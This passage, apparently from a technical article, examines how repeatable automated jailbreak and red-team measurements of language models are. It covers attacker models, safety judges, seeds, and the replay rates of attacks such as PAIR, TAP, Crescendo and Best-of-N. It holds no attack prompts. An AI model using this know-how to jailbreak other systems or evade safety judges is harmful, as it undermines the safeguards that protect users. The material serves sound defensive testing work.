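The attack succeeded on about 74% of the goals. Each run produces a list of 100 results, with a 1 for each goal reached and a 0 for each goal missed. The correlation φ between two lists is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620.

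The correlation is easier to interpret as a number of goals. If both runs have the same success rate p, the share of goals that succeed in both is

p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.74 and φ = 0.62, this is 0.548 + 0.119, or about 0.67. Of the 74 goals that succeed in the first run, about 67 succeed again in the second and 7 do not. Another 7 goals succeed only in the second run, so the rate is still 74%. If the two runs were unrelated, only about 55 of the 74 would succeed again.

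A developer who compares the two lists might conclude that an update fixed seven weaknesses and introduced seven others, while a release manager who looks only at the rate would correctly see that nothing had changed.

The prompts repeated far less than the goals. No more than 2% of the final prompts were the same in any two runs, so the second run reached nearly all of the 67 recurring goals with a different prompt. The seeds caused the prompts to differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran two attacks that involve no search, and these were byte-for-byte identical in every run.

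The lists overlap as much as they do because some goals are much easier than others. In a statistical model that Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted to all their runs, including those with safeguards, the choice of goal accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. A second run therefore tends to reach the easy goals again and miss the hard ones, and most of the goals whose outcome changes are probably of middling difficulty.

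### Separating the search from the judge and the decoding

The correlation of 0.620 reflects every source of variation. The search starts from different random numbers, the judge may change its verdict, and the target may word its reply differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the variation from the judge and from the target separately by holding everything else constant.

They tested the judge by sending identical text to the same model at temperature 0 and comparing 6,474 pairs of calls. The judge's score differed in 17.6% of the pairs, and its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7%. To reduce this noise, they had the judge assess each reply five times and used the majority verdict.

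They then judged all the replies from one run again and compared majority verdicts from separate sets of calls. The average correlation was 0.926. At a success rate of 74%, this means the verdict changes for about 3 of 100 goals, compared with about 15 at a correlation of 0.620. A tester who calls the judge only once per reply should expect something closer to the 4.7%.

To test the target, Alotaibi and Ahmed resent 700 prompts from the searches with the safeguards in place. Even under greedy decoding, 6.3% of the replies differed from the originals. Half of the differing pairs matched for at least the first 448 characters. They attribute the differences to batch effects, because the second round grouped the prompts differently.

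They conclude that most of the difference between runs comes from the search. The evidence supports this but doesn't give an exact share for each source. The 6.3% counts every reply whose text changed, and many of those replies would still get the same verdict. Even if half of those verdicts changed, decoding and the judge together would explain only about 6 of the 15 goals that differ. The result was also almost unchanged when a human reader's labels replaced the judge's on the replies the reader had assessed, with a mean correlation of 0.594.

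An adaptive attack repeats only if every reply repeats, so a change in 6.3% of replies makes a long attack unlikely to repeat. If each reply repeats with probability 0.937, independently of the others, a transcript with ten replies repeats with probability 0.937^10, or about 52%. For a full PAIR search of 90 prompts, the probability is 0.3%. Both figures assume that the attacker model and the judge repeat perfectly, which they usually don't.

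By the same calculation, a ten-reply transcript would repeat about 0.5% of the time at the 58.5% match rate that Monteuuis and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This assumes that replies are independent, which is probably not true on a real server, since a busy hour could affect many of them at once.

### Harder targets and smaller searches

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna-7B, an old model that is easy to attack, because they could not compare failures on a target that hardly ever fails. They also repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more often, and tried a second attacker on Vicuna. The second attacker was a language model that reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt, much as PAIR does.

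The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to their results and show how many of 100 goals would succeed if both runs had the same success rate.

| Target and attacker | Success rate | Mean correlation | Succeed again in the second run | Succeed in at least one of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, genetic search | 74% | 0.620 | 67 of 74 | 81 |
| Vicuna-7B, attacker model | 22% | 0.296 | 10 of 22 | 34 |
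| Llama-2-7b-chat, genetic search | 15% | 0.304 | 6 of 15 | 24 |

When attacks seldom succeed, more than half of the goals they reach change from one run to the next. Most testers of current products are probably closer to this situation than to the first row. A second run is also more useful when attacks seldom succeed. It would raise the number of goals reached from 22 to about 34 with the attacker model, but only from 74 to about 81 with the genetic search on Vicuna.

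The attacker model typically tried 24 prompts per goal and the genetic search 720. A longer search would probably reach more of the same goals each time, so the table does not show that attacker models are less repeatable than genetic searches. The study also covers only single prompts, not conversations like those in Crescendo.

Low success rates make the correlation hard to measure. On Llama-2, it was 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171 for the three pairs of runs. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had only the 0.504 figure, which supported a conclusion about the safeguards that the third run overturned. They warn against relying on a single pair of runs.

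Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much the success rate varies between seeds. They ran Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo with five seeds each on open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In most set-ups, the rates for different seeds were within 20 percentage points of each other. The widest spread was 50 points, for Best-of-N with the larger of two judge models and a rule that required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

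These figures are hard to interpret because the size of the test set is unclear. The paper's results section mentions 10 prompts, while an appendix bases its error margins on 1,000. With 10 prompts, one changed result moves the rate by 10 percentage points, so a 20-point spread would be a difference of only two results.

PAIR and TAP write messages that depend on earlier replies, yet their success rates varied less between seeds than Best-of-N's. This can happen because the rate counts only whether any path succeeded, and a different path can still succeed. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend that testers who need an absolute success rate average it over at least three seeds.

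## What changes when the attacker model is replaced

Tests done months apart often use different attacker models, and the choice of attacker can affect the result more than any change to the target. Erdem ran each attacker 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56, and the small open model qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25. A tester who switched from qwen2.5-coder:14b to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have seen the success rate more than triple on an unchanged server.

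### Retired and renamed models

Anthropic has already withdrawn one of those four attackers, Claude Sonnet 4. Make, an automation service, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that requests to the model would return an error after that date, about a month after Erdem's study appeared. Make recommends switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is reasonable for an office workflow but gives a tester a different attacker. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, so the old model may remain available for a while on another company's cloud.

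Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "limitations on research" among the downsides of retiring models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights, but that alone doesn't let outsiders run the models.

OpenAI also retires the fixed versions that careful testers choose, so using a snapshot of a hosted model only postpones the change. In April 2026, OpenAI announced shutdown dates for some older GPT snapshots in *Deprecations* and named a substitute for each.

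Some model names are designed to point to different models over time. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced gpt-5.6-cyber for approved security testers in August 2026, along with names such as "daybreak-red-latest", and added gpt-6-cyber on November 5. If the "latest" name was switched to the new model, the attacker model changed that day for testers who used that name.

### Attackers that refuse

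An attacker model's safety training may lead it to refuse to write the messages an attack needs. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, tried several models as attackers on 100 harmful goals and found that only the Qwen-3 family complied consistently. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for about a fifth of the goals or fewer. The success rate can't exceed the share of goals for which the attacker writes a usable attack.

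| Target | Goals for which Llama-3.3-70B wrote a usable attack | Success rate with Qwen-3 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 65% |

Switching from Qwen-3 to Llama would have lowered the measured rate by at least 48 percentage points on each of these targets. A tester who looked only at the rate would have concluded that the targets had become more secure.

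*CoP* (2025) describes the same problem with Grok-2, which consistently refused to plan attacks when the researchers showed it the harmful request directly. Both papers compare different models, so they don't show a newer version refusing what an older one accepted. But a provider could easily cause that change by strengthening a model's safety training.

Failed requests can also look like refusals. An early draft of Erdem's study reported that Claude had refused in 42% of runs. According to the full logs, Anthropic's overloaded servers had rejected 91 of 1,135 calls. Erdem's program treated those errors as refusals and did not retry the calls, which cut 39 of the 100 runs short. All 61 uninterrupted runs succeeded, so Claude might have ranked first if the program had waited and retried.

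An attack tool should therefore record separately whether the target resisted, the attacker refused, or the request failed. Goals with only attacker refusals or errors are untested. Leaving them out of the success rate is better than counting them as safe, but it doesn't make two attackers comparable. An attacker that often refuses probably accepts the milder goals, and Rahman and colleagues found that even the attacks Llama completed were mostly weak.

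### Stronger attackers

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured the effect of attacker strength across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP on 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 tries per goal. They first fine-tuned the 22 attacker models to stop refusing, so that a reluctant attacker would not look like a weak one. A separate judge scored the replies afterwards and did not influence the search.

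Each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, served as the measure of its general capability. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to attack, and success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the strongest attacker's.

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line that predicts success from the gap between the two models' capabilities. They fitted it on the logit scale, where a success rate p becomes

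logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If an attack succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p / (1 − p). When the logarithm of these odds rises in a straight line with attacker strength, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, so the same gain in strength changes the success rate a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%.

Capability is only a rough guide to how well a target will resist attacks. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their capability scores predicted, probably because Meta had trained them heavily for safety. The fit also doesn't cover attackers trained specifically to attack other models.

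*GPT-Red* (2026) tested one such attacker by comparing its trained model, GPT-Red, with an ordinary GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft scenarios against the same coding agent. Both attackers used the same surrounding program, and each ran three times from a fresh start. This setup isolates the effect of the attacker model well. However, each attacker could carry lessons from one scenario to the next within a run, so the ten scenarios are not independent trials, and the comparison has only three independent runs per attacker.

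### Changes in the tool around the model

The attacker model's behavior also depends on the tool's instructions, message templates and rules for retrying. Erdem's program, for instance, kept the full conversation for the local Qwen model but only about the last ten messages for the hosted ones, so Erdem couldn't tell whether differences in how the attackers reused stolen passwords came from the models or from how much of the conversation the program kept.

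Commercial tools change these parts often. According to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*, the company added an attack strategy called jailbreak:meta in October 2025 and claimed it was up to 50% more effective than some multi-turn attacks. In November it added Hydra, which adapts to the target's replies over a conversation, and in January 2026 it added an option to cap the number of tests per strategy. A team that updated the tool and switched on the new strategies could have found more leaks in an unchanged product.

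A vendor that generates attacks on its own servers can replace the attacker model without releasing a new version of the tool. Promptfoo's notes from August 2025 to January 2026 mention no such replacement, but customers can't rule one out because a vendor doesn't have to announce it.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much these details matter. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers. One agent turned each paper into a plan, a second wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan line by line. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also read the original code. The researchers then ran each rebuilt attack in one of the settings its paper had used, with the same target model and, where practical, the same judge.

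The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from those reported in the papers by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ignoring the sign, and the differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. PAIR scored 64% instead of 62%, and TAP 86% instead of 94%. With the sign included, the rebuilt attacks succeeded only 0.26 points more often on average, partly because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out.

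The average also reflects a one-sided correction. If an attack scored more than 10 points below its published rate, an agent got another chance to repair it, but attacks that scored too high were left unchanged. The repairs shrank the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the average across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, that average would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published rates.

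Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks again from the paper text alone, and the average success rate fell to 66.5%, from 86.3% when the agents could read the original code. One attack's rate fell by 48.6 points. They chose these five partly because some had beaten their published rates by the most, so the average loss across all the attacks may be smaller. The code mostly supplied details missing from the papers, such as default settings and output formats. Better retries also helped one rebuilt attack beat its published rate by 20 points.

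Recording only the attacker model's name leaves out settings that can change the result by tens of points. The record should also include the tool's version, its templates, the number of tries, and how much of the conversation the attacker sees.

### Separating the attacker from the target

In another invented example, the shop tests its assistant in spring and again in autumn. By autumn the developers have updated the assistant, and the testers have switched to a newer attacker model. The attack succeeds on 30% of the goals both times. The shop might conclude that the update did nothing, but suppose the testers had also run the two missing combinations:

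| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 30% | 18% |
| New attacker | 45% | 30% |

The update lowered the attack success rate by 12 points with the old attacker and by 15 points with the new one. The new attacker's success rate was 15 points higher than the old attacker's on the old assistant and 12 points higher on the new assistant. Comparing the old attacker on the old assistant with the new attacker on the new assistant therefore shows no change in the success rate, even though the update lowered it with both attackers.

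The update roughly halved the odds of a successful attack with both attackers, from 0.43 to 0.22 with the old one and from 0.82 to 0.43 with the new one. It looks slightly more effective against the new attacker mostly because the change is measured in percentage points.

Testers can separate the two effects without all four results, as long as both attackers have faced one common target. If the old assistant is no longer available, they can run the old attacker on the new assistant. With the 18% result, the apparent lack of change splits into −12 points for the update and +12 for the attacker. If the old attacker is no longer available, they can run the new one on the old assistant, and the split is −15 and +15. If neither is available, no later test can separate the effects. It is therefore best to run the extra comparison before a provider retires the old attacker, while both models still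 accept requests.

Running all four combinations also shows whether the update works only against the old attacker. Suppose the new attacker had scored 45% on both versions of the assistant. The developers might then have blocked some phrases that the old attacker often used without fixing the underlying fault.

All the combinations need the same goals, judge and number of tries, and enough goals to distinguish real differences from chance. If each rate comes from a separate set of 100 independent goals, the 12-point drop has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The 3-point difference between the 12-point and 15-point drops has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. Using the same goals throughout usually reduces these errors, but variation between runs of the same attacker increases them, so each combination should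 be run several times.

The shop should report the two effects separately. The developers need to know that the update reduced successful attacks by both attackers. Whoever decides whether the assistant is safe enough to release needs to know that the new attacker succeeds 30% of the time against the updated assistant.

### Targets that helped to write the attacks

Comparing targets is also unfair if one of them was used to produce the attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that transforms harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques and sends them to a panel of open models. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does not score any model that it used to create the attacks or tune their settings, because those attacks may work unusually well on that model.

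The rule failed once, when one of the eleven attacks in the published results used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts. The panel included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, a compressed version of the same model. MLCommons noticed the overlap only after collecting the replies, and kept both the attack and the model.

Maple and colleagues estimated how much this could have distorted the model's result. Let R be the share of the model's replies to all eleven attacks that broke the rules, and suppose that each attack contributes equally. In the worst case, the affected attack succeeded every time. The other ten then average (11R − 1)/10, which is lower than R by

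R − (11R − 1)/10 = (1 − R)/10

For a model at the benchmark's average of 18.65%, the difference would be about 8 percentage points. Maple and colleagues conclude that removing the attack would not change the Qwen model's grade. But MLCommons had also used this model and two others to choose the strongest settings for every attack, and removing one attack does not correct for that.

Version 1.1 will check the candidates against a list of attack-writing and judging models before the test begins. It will match them by checkpoint (the specific set of trained weights), not by the name a company serves the model under. Testers can identify their own attackers the same way. A checksum of the model file is not enough, because compression changes the file, so the record should also state which original model each copy came from.

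### Pinned and current attackers

A tester can avoid most of these changes by keeping their own copy of an open-weight attacker and using it for years. An attacker hosted on someone else's server can become unavailable even though its weights are public. MLCommons lost two of the ten open models it had selected as targets this way, when the hosting company, Together AI, changed its catalogue.

A pinned attacker cannot start refusing goals it used to accept, and if the software and settings are also fixed, it allows a fair comparison between product versions. But a team can only pin a model that will write attacks, and in the tests by Rahman and colleagues, only one model family did. Panfilov and colleagues widened the choice by removing the attackers' safety training, but the resulting models need careful access controls. Under the MLCommons rule, a team that pins a Qwen model also cannot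 fairly score that same model as a target.

The more serious problem is that a pinned attacker becomes too weak as the product improves. If every product update halves the odds of success, an attacker that starts with a 30% success rate falls to 2.6% after four updates and 1.3% after five. In a test with 100 goals, the fifth update would reduce the expected number of successes from about three to one, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. The attacker still gives repeatable results, but they can no longer show whether the product is improving.

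A low score from an old attacker can also be falsely reassuring. When Fang and colleagues ran all their rebuilt attacks on ten models, TAP, which dates from 2023, never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while another attack succeeded 94% of the time.

A current hosted attacker model gives a better idea of what a capable adversary could do today, though it is only one possible adversary. Its results are hard to compare over time. OpenAI released gpt-6-cyber three months after gpt-5.6-cyber, so a team that always used the newest specialised model would have had to change attackers in that time.

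Most teams do best with both a pinned attacker and a current one. The pinned attacker can run on every change to the product, where repeatability matters most, and the current one before major releases. When the pinned attacker's success rate gets close to zero, the team should choose a stronger replacement and run the old and new attackers on the same version of the product before dropping the old one.

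## When the verdict changes and the attack does not

Replacing the judge can change a result as much as replacing the attacker, and the same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose the garden chairs in the invented shop are going to 14 Elm Road. The assistant replies that it can't open the order, but that parcels to Elm Road usually arrive before noon. One judge might count this as a leak and another might not. A third might count it as a leak on one run and not on the next.

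If a judge gives different verdicts on the same response, the tester can collect several verdicts and take the majority. This doesn't help when a new judge applies a different standard, because repeated verdicts only measure the new standard more precisely.

A tester can measure the faults separately with a set of stored replies. The old judge scores every reply twice and the new judge scores every reply once. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, use a simple subtraction for this kind of comparison:

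excess = P_change − P_repeat

P_repeat is how often two verdicts on the same reply differ when the judge stays the same, and P_change is how often they differ after the judge changes. Subtracting P_repeat from P_change estimates the effect of the change. If the old judge's verdicts differ between runs on 5 of 100 replies, and the new judge's verdicts differ from the old one's on 20, roughly 15 of those differences come from the new standard. When Weng and colleagues reworded the instructions of a GPT-5.4-mini judge without changing their meaning, 7% to 9% of its verdicts changed, but 6.8% changed even with identical instructions, so the rewording explained few of the changes.

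### How often a judge contradicts itself

That 6.8% was the highest rate among the five judges that Weng and colleagues tested on records of AI agents at work. Each judge assessed each record three times at temperature 0. Pairs of verdicts differed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model tested, so a larger judge is not always more consistent. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous records, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary logs. They are still close to the 4.7% that Alotaibi and Ahmed found with a single judge.

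Temperature has a large effect on how consistently a judge model gives the same verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models 50 times which of two replies was better. At temperature 1, about 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature 0, the share fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The study covered only 29 general tasks with closely matched replies, so the percentages may not carry over to safety verdicts.

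The average also hid a large difference between tasks. On 14 of the 29 tasks, only 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. One verdict was usually enough for the first group, while the second needed 15 to match the 50-vote majority 90% of the time. Attack testers could therefore save money by asking for three verdicts on every reply and paying for more only when the three disagree.

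A success rate is much steadier than a single verdict, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, GPT-4o mini scored 200 replies per task ten times. The average scores moved by only a small fraction of the gap between strong and weak models. A release manager who looks at a rate over hundreds of replies can therefore tolerate some noise in the judge, but this averaging doesn't help a developer who has received a single finding.

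### What ten verdicts in a row measure

In their study of Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, Monteuuis and colleagues also measured how a judge's inconsistency affects the success rate. Their judges were two versions of Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful text. An attack usually counts as a success after one harmful verdict. When the researchers required ten in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%.

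The paper's description of its method says that the repeated step queries only the judge, although another passage mentions generating new replies. If only the judge is queried again, the results don't show that many of these attacks fail when someone repeats them. The abstract can give that impression because it describes prompts that must succeed on more than one attempt.

The results show that the judge scored the same reply ten times. With the judge at temperature 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave exactly the same success rates as requiring one, even though the targets were still running at temperature 0.5. Ten fresh replies per attack would have included some refusals, which would have lowered the success rate even with a perfectly consistent judge. The drop of 12 to 24 points therefore measures how inconsistently the judge scores a fixed reply. It doesn't measure how often the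 attack would work if the tester sent it to the target again.

An attack that passes this test has produced one reply that the judge consistently labels harmful, but the attack may still fail on the next try. The researchers did repeat the attack itself earlier, during the search, when they sent a candidate prompt to the target up to ten times and kept it only if every reply was judged harmful. This raised the success rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points, compared with keeping a prompt after one success.

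Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 had the largest effect. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo's success rate fell from 86% to 32%. Even slight randomness in the verdicts can cause a drop this large. A reply with a 90% chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1 gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10), whereas at temperature 0 it gets all ten every time.

Temperature 0 is still the better setting for most tests, but the resulting label doesn't show how close the decision was. A reply with a 51% chance of a harmful verdict gets the same label as one with a 99% chance. Some judges report the probability of their verdict, and testers should store it when it is available. Replies near 50% are the most likely to get a different verdict after a small change to the judge.

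The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. According to its introduction, a higher judge temperature "inflates" the success rate after a single verdict by up to 54 points, but according to its results section, it "collapses" the rate by 15 to 54 points. The Crescendo figures support the results section.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the number of prompts. The four success rates quoted here are all multiples of 2%, which fits the lower figure of 10 prompts, with five seeds each. If so, Crescendo fell from 43 successes out of 50 to 16. That drop is too large to be luck, but any single rate could easily be off by 10 points.

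### When a new judge applies another standard

Replacing the judge can change verdicts much more than noise does. Erez and colleagues tested this by using garak 0.13.2 to run 25 categories of attack against three models (Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), with up to 100 prompts per category. Three runs produced about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs, and two judges scored every pair. One was garak's own, which in most categories is a fixed rule such as a search for refusal phrases. The other was Grok-4.1 with general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

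The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the pairs in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half the pairs, so the choice of judge largely determined the success rate. In one of those six, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they disagreed on 97%.

To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues added a third model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. They gave it the goal, the attack and the reply, but not the earlier verdicts, and instructed it to identify the goal, check whether the reply achieved it fully, partly or not at all, and only then decide. Over the 22 disputed categories, garak's own judges matched the verifier 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time, which is reported as the gain in accuracy from replacing garak's judges with Grok.

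"Accuracy" here means agreement with another language model. If Grok and GPT-5.2 misclassify a reply in the same way, the error counts as a correct answer. Erez partly checked for this by labelling 200 replies by hand, and the verifier matched those labels 93% of the time. That is reassuring overall, but the sample has only about eight replies per category, and one person labelled them all. The verifier also counted failed attacks as successes more often than it missed successful ones, ten times compared with four.

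Some categories show why a single average is a poor guide to choosing a judge. The percentages give agreement with the verifier.

| Attack category | garak's own judge | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Recited training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |

In four of the 22 categories, including the last two in the table, garak's own judge did better. Replacing the judge in 17 categories gave overall accuracy of 89.9%, slightly above the 89.3% from replacing it in all 22. Combining Grok with two other models by majority vote didn't help. The vote matched the verifier 88.1% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvoted the stronger one.

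Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction, depending on the judge. This is an upper limit, not an observed change. They took the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed and used it as the margin on each side of the measured rate. Suppose that, of N replies, a are flagged only by the first judge and b only by the second. The judges disagree on (a + b)/N of the replies, but the success rate changes by only (a − b)/N. A disagreement of 33% moves the rate by 33 points only if the same judge flags every disputed reply.

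A judge's instructions are as much a part of it as its model. When Weng and colleagues swapped a strict safety policy for a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, as they should. But moving the policy's exceptions to the front, which kept the meaning the same, also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal noise. Even an edit meant only to tidy the instructions between two runs may therefore produce a different judge.

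### When the judges agree and are wrong

Different judges often disagree about the same reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against multi-turn attacks, found only moderate correlation between the verdicts of several judges and warns against treating the attack success rate from any one judge as the truth. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that how much six judges disagreed depended on which aspect of safety they assessed.

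However, judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, including Best-of-N, PAIR and plain harmful requests. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong by the human labels.

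The title refers to the judges' average accuracy, which was only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. That result applies to hard cases, because the researchers saved labour by sending people only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The set therefore contains few plain refusals, which judges usually recognise. A judge that scores 55% on these replies could still judge most replies in a complete run correctly.

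The findings in a complete run, however, consist entirely of replies that a judge has flagged. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its remark that labels become less common towards the harmful end of the scale supports the counts. If the counts are right, people rated only about 22% of StrongREJECT's "successes" harmful.

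Long searches make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, a search that sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.999^1000), and a tool that stops at the first flagged reply records it as the finding. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for false successes and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

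A success rate can even be highly repeatable and badly wrong. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

With p = 5%, s = 95% and f = 5%, the reported rate is 9.5%. Every rerun with the same judge will give about 9.5%, nearly double the true rate, and half of the recorded findings will be false. The share of false findings grows as the product improves. At a true rate of 1%, the same judge reports 5.9%, and five out of six findings are false.

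### Re-judging stored replies

A tester can apply a new judge to an old run, but not a new attacker or target. This requires a log with the full text of every reply and tool call, because another judge cannot rescore a run from verdicts alone.

Common tools can rescore stored output. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can score one stored log with several judge models in turn and append the new scores to the old ones, as AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows. PyRIT's BatchScorer component similarly scores replies stored in the tool's database and, according to Microsoft, never contacts the target.

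Suppose the shop measured a success rate of 30% in spring with its old judge and 42% in autumn with a new one. It then runs the new judge on the stored spring replies, which requires neither the old judge nor the old assistant, and the new judge flags 41%. When the same judge scores both runs, the rise is only one percentage point, so the change of judge explains almost all of the original 12-point rise.

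The comparison is less exact for adaptive attacks, because the old judge also guided the search. If the spring search stopped when the old judge returned 1, and the new judge returns 0 for that reply, the goal now counts as a failure. A search guided by the new judge would have continued and might have succeeded. Re-judging an old run with a stricter judge can therefore understate how successful the attack would have been if that judge had guided it. A more lenient judge may score some earlier replies as successes that the old judge scored as failures, so the tester should re-judge every reply, not just the last one in each search.

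The steering matters more for some methods than for others. When Monteuuis and colleagues changed the judge's temperature during the search, Best-of-N's success rate varied by up to 30 points with the larger judge. In all their other set-ups, the success rate varied by at most 8 points.

According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect has a setting that lets an error in the judge trigger a rerun of the whole test case, including a new reply from the target. A tester who wants to measure the judge alone should leave that setting off and rescore the stored replies.

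Auditors also need to be careful with logs from other people. When UK AISI's *inspect score* command re-scores a log, it runs code that the log names, so UK AISI warns users to run the command only on logs they trust.

### What to record about the judge

Researchers need to record the judge's settings as well as which model did the judging. PyRIT computes a short code, called a hash, from the judge's type and settings, so it treats a judge as new even if only the temperature changes. It stores the judge's measured accuracy under the same hash. The tool looks up this accuracy and prints it beside the results of a scan (Microsoft, 2026), so readers can at least see when a weak judge produced a high success rate.

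Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists the model version, the date of the check, the required output format, the number of repeat verdicts, and what the program does when it can't read the judge's answer. The last item matters because in their tests they had to drop 55 of 300 records for Gemini 3 Flash, whose verdicts the program could not read. Unreadable verdicts belong in a separate column, as do refusals by the attacker.

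A tester can pin an open-weight judge such as Llama Guard the same way as an attacker model, by saving its instructions and settings with the model file. To detect changes in a hosted judge, the tester can keep a few hundred human-labeled replies, many of them borderline, and have the judge score them before every run.

### Judging by effects

The best way to avoid an inconsistent judge is to test for something that a program can check exactly. In the shop, the tester knows the planted address, so a short program can search each reply for "14 Elm Road" and always give the same reply the same verdict. It can also search the log for a call to the lookup tool that returned the second customer's order. In UK AISI's Inspect, scorers can also examine the isolated computer where an agent worked and check, for example, whether the agent changed a file.

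A fixed rule makes a verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct. The garak rules that matched the verifier only 2% of the time on false claims were just as repeatable as a search for an address. They failed because they relied on the wording of the reply, and a model can refuse in words the rules don't cover. Garak's rules did better than Grok at detecting recited training text, where there is a specific passage to look for.

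Searching for the exact address misses partial and disguised leaks. The reply about parcels to Elm Road doesn't contain the full address, and an attacker might ask the assistant to spell it backwards. The tester can plant a more distinctive secret, such as an unusual street name, and search for its parts and for common encodings. Checking the tool call catches both cases, but it also flags conversations in which the assistant fetched the wrong order and didn't reveal it. The shop has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a successful attack. For a developer it probably should, because the lookup tool has returned data that the customer had no right to see.

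Many goals leave no such trace. Whether a reply gives useful help with a crime, for example, depends on its meaning, so a person or a language model has to judge it. The tester can keep the judge fixed, collect several verdicts on each reply, and have a person read every finding before anyone bases a fix on it.

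## How often a finding works: from one success to a replay rate

Even if the judge was right about a finding, one success gives little idea of how often the attack will work again. The finding's replay rate is the probability p that the recorded attack works each time the tester sends it to the shop's assistant in a fresh conversation with the same planted data. A finding with p = 0.9 and a finding with p = 0.01 look identical in a log that holds one success for each.

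### At least once, or every time

An attacker who can retry needs only one success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N in N independent tries. Someone who checks a report may instead want the attack to work on every one of k tries, which has probability

p^k

| Tries | p = 0.1, at least once | p = 0.1, every time | p = 0.5, at least once | p = 0.5, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
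| 3 | 27% | 0.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An attacker who gets ten tries with an attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the same attack would almost certainly fail the strict check over ten tries.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue for the strict rule in *The Great Pretender*. Attacks that pass it are reliable, but the rule discards many that would work if an attacker tried them twice.

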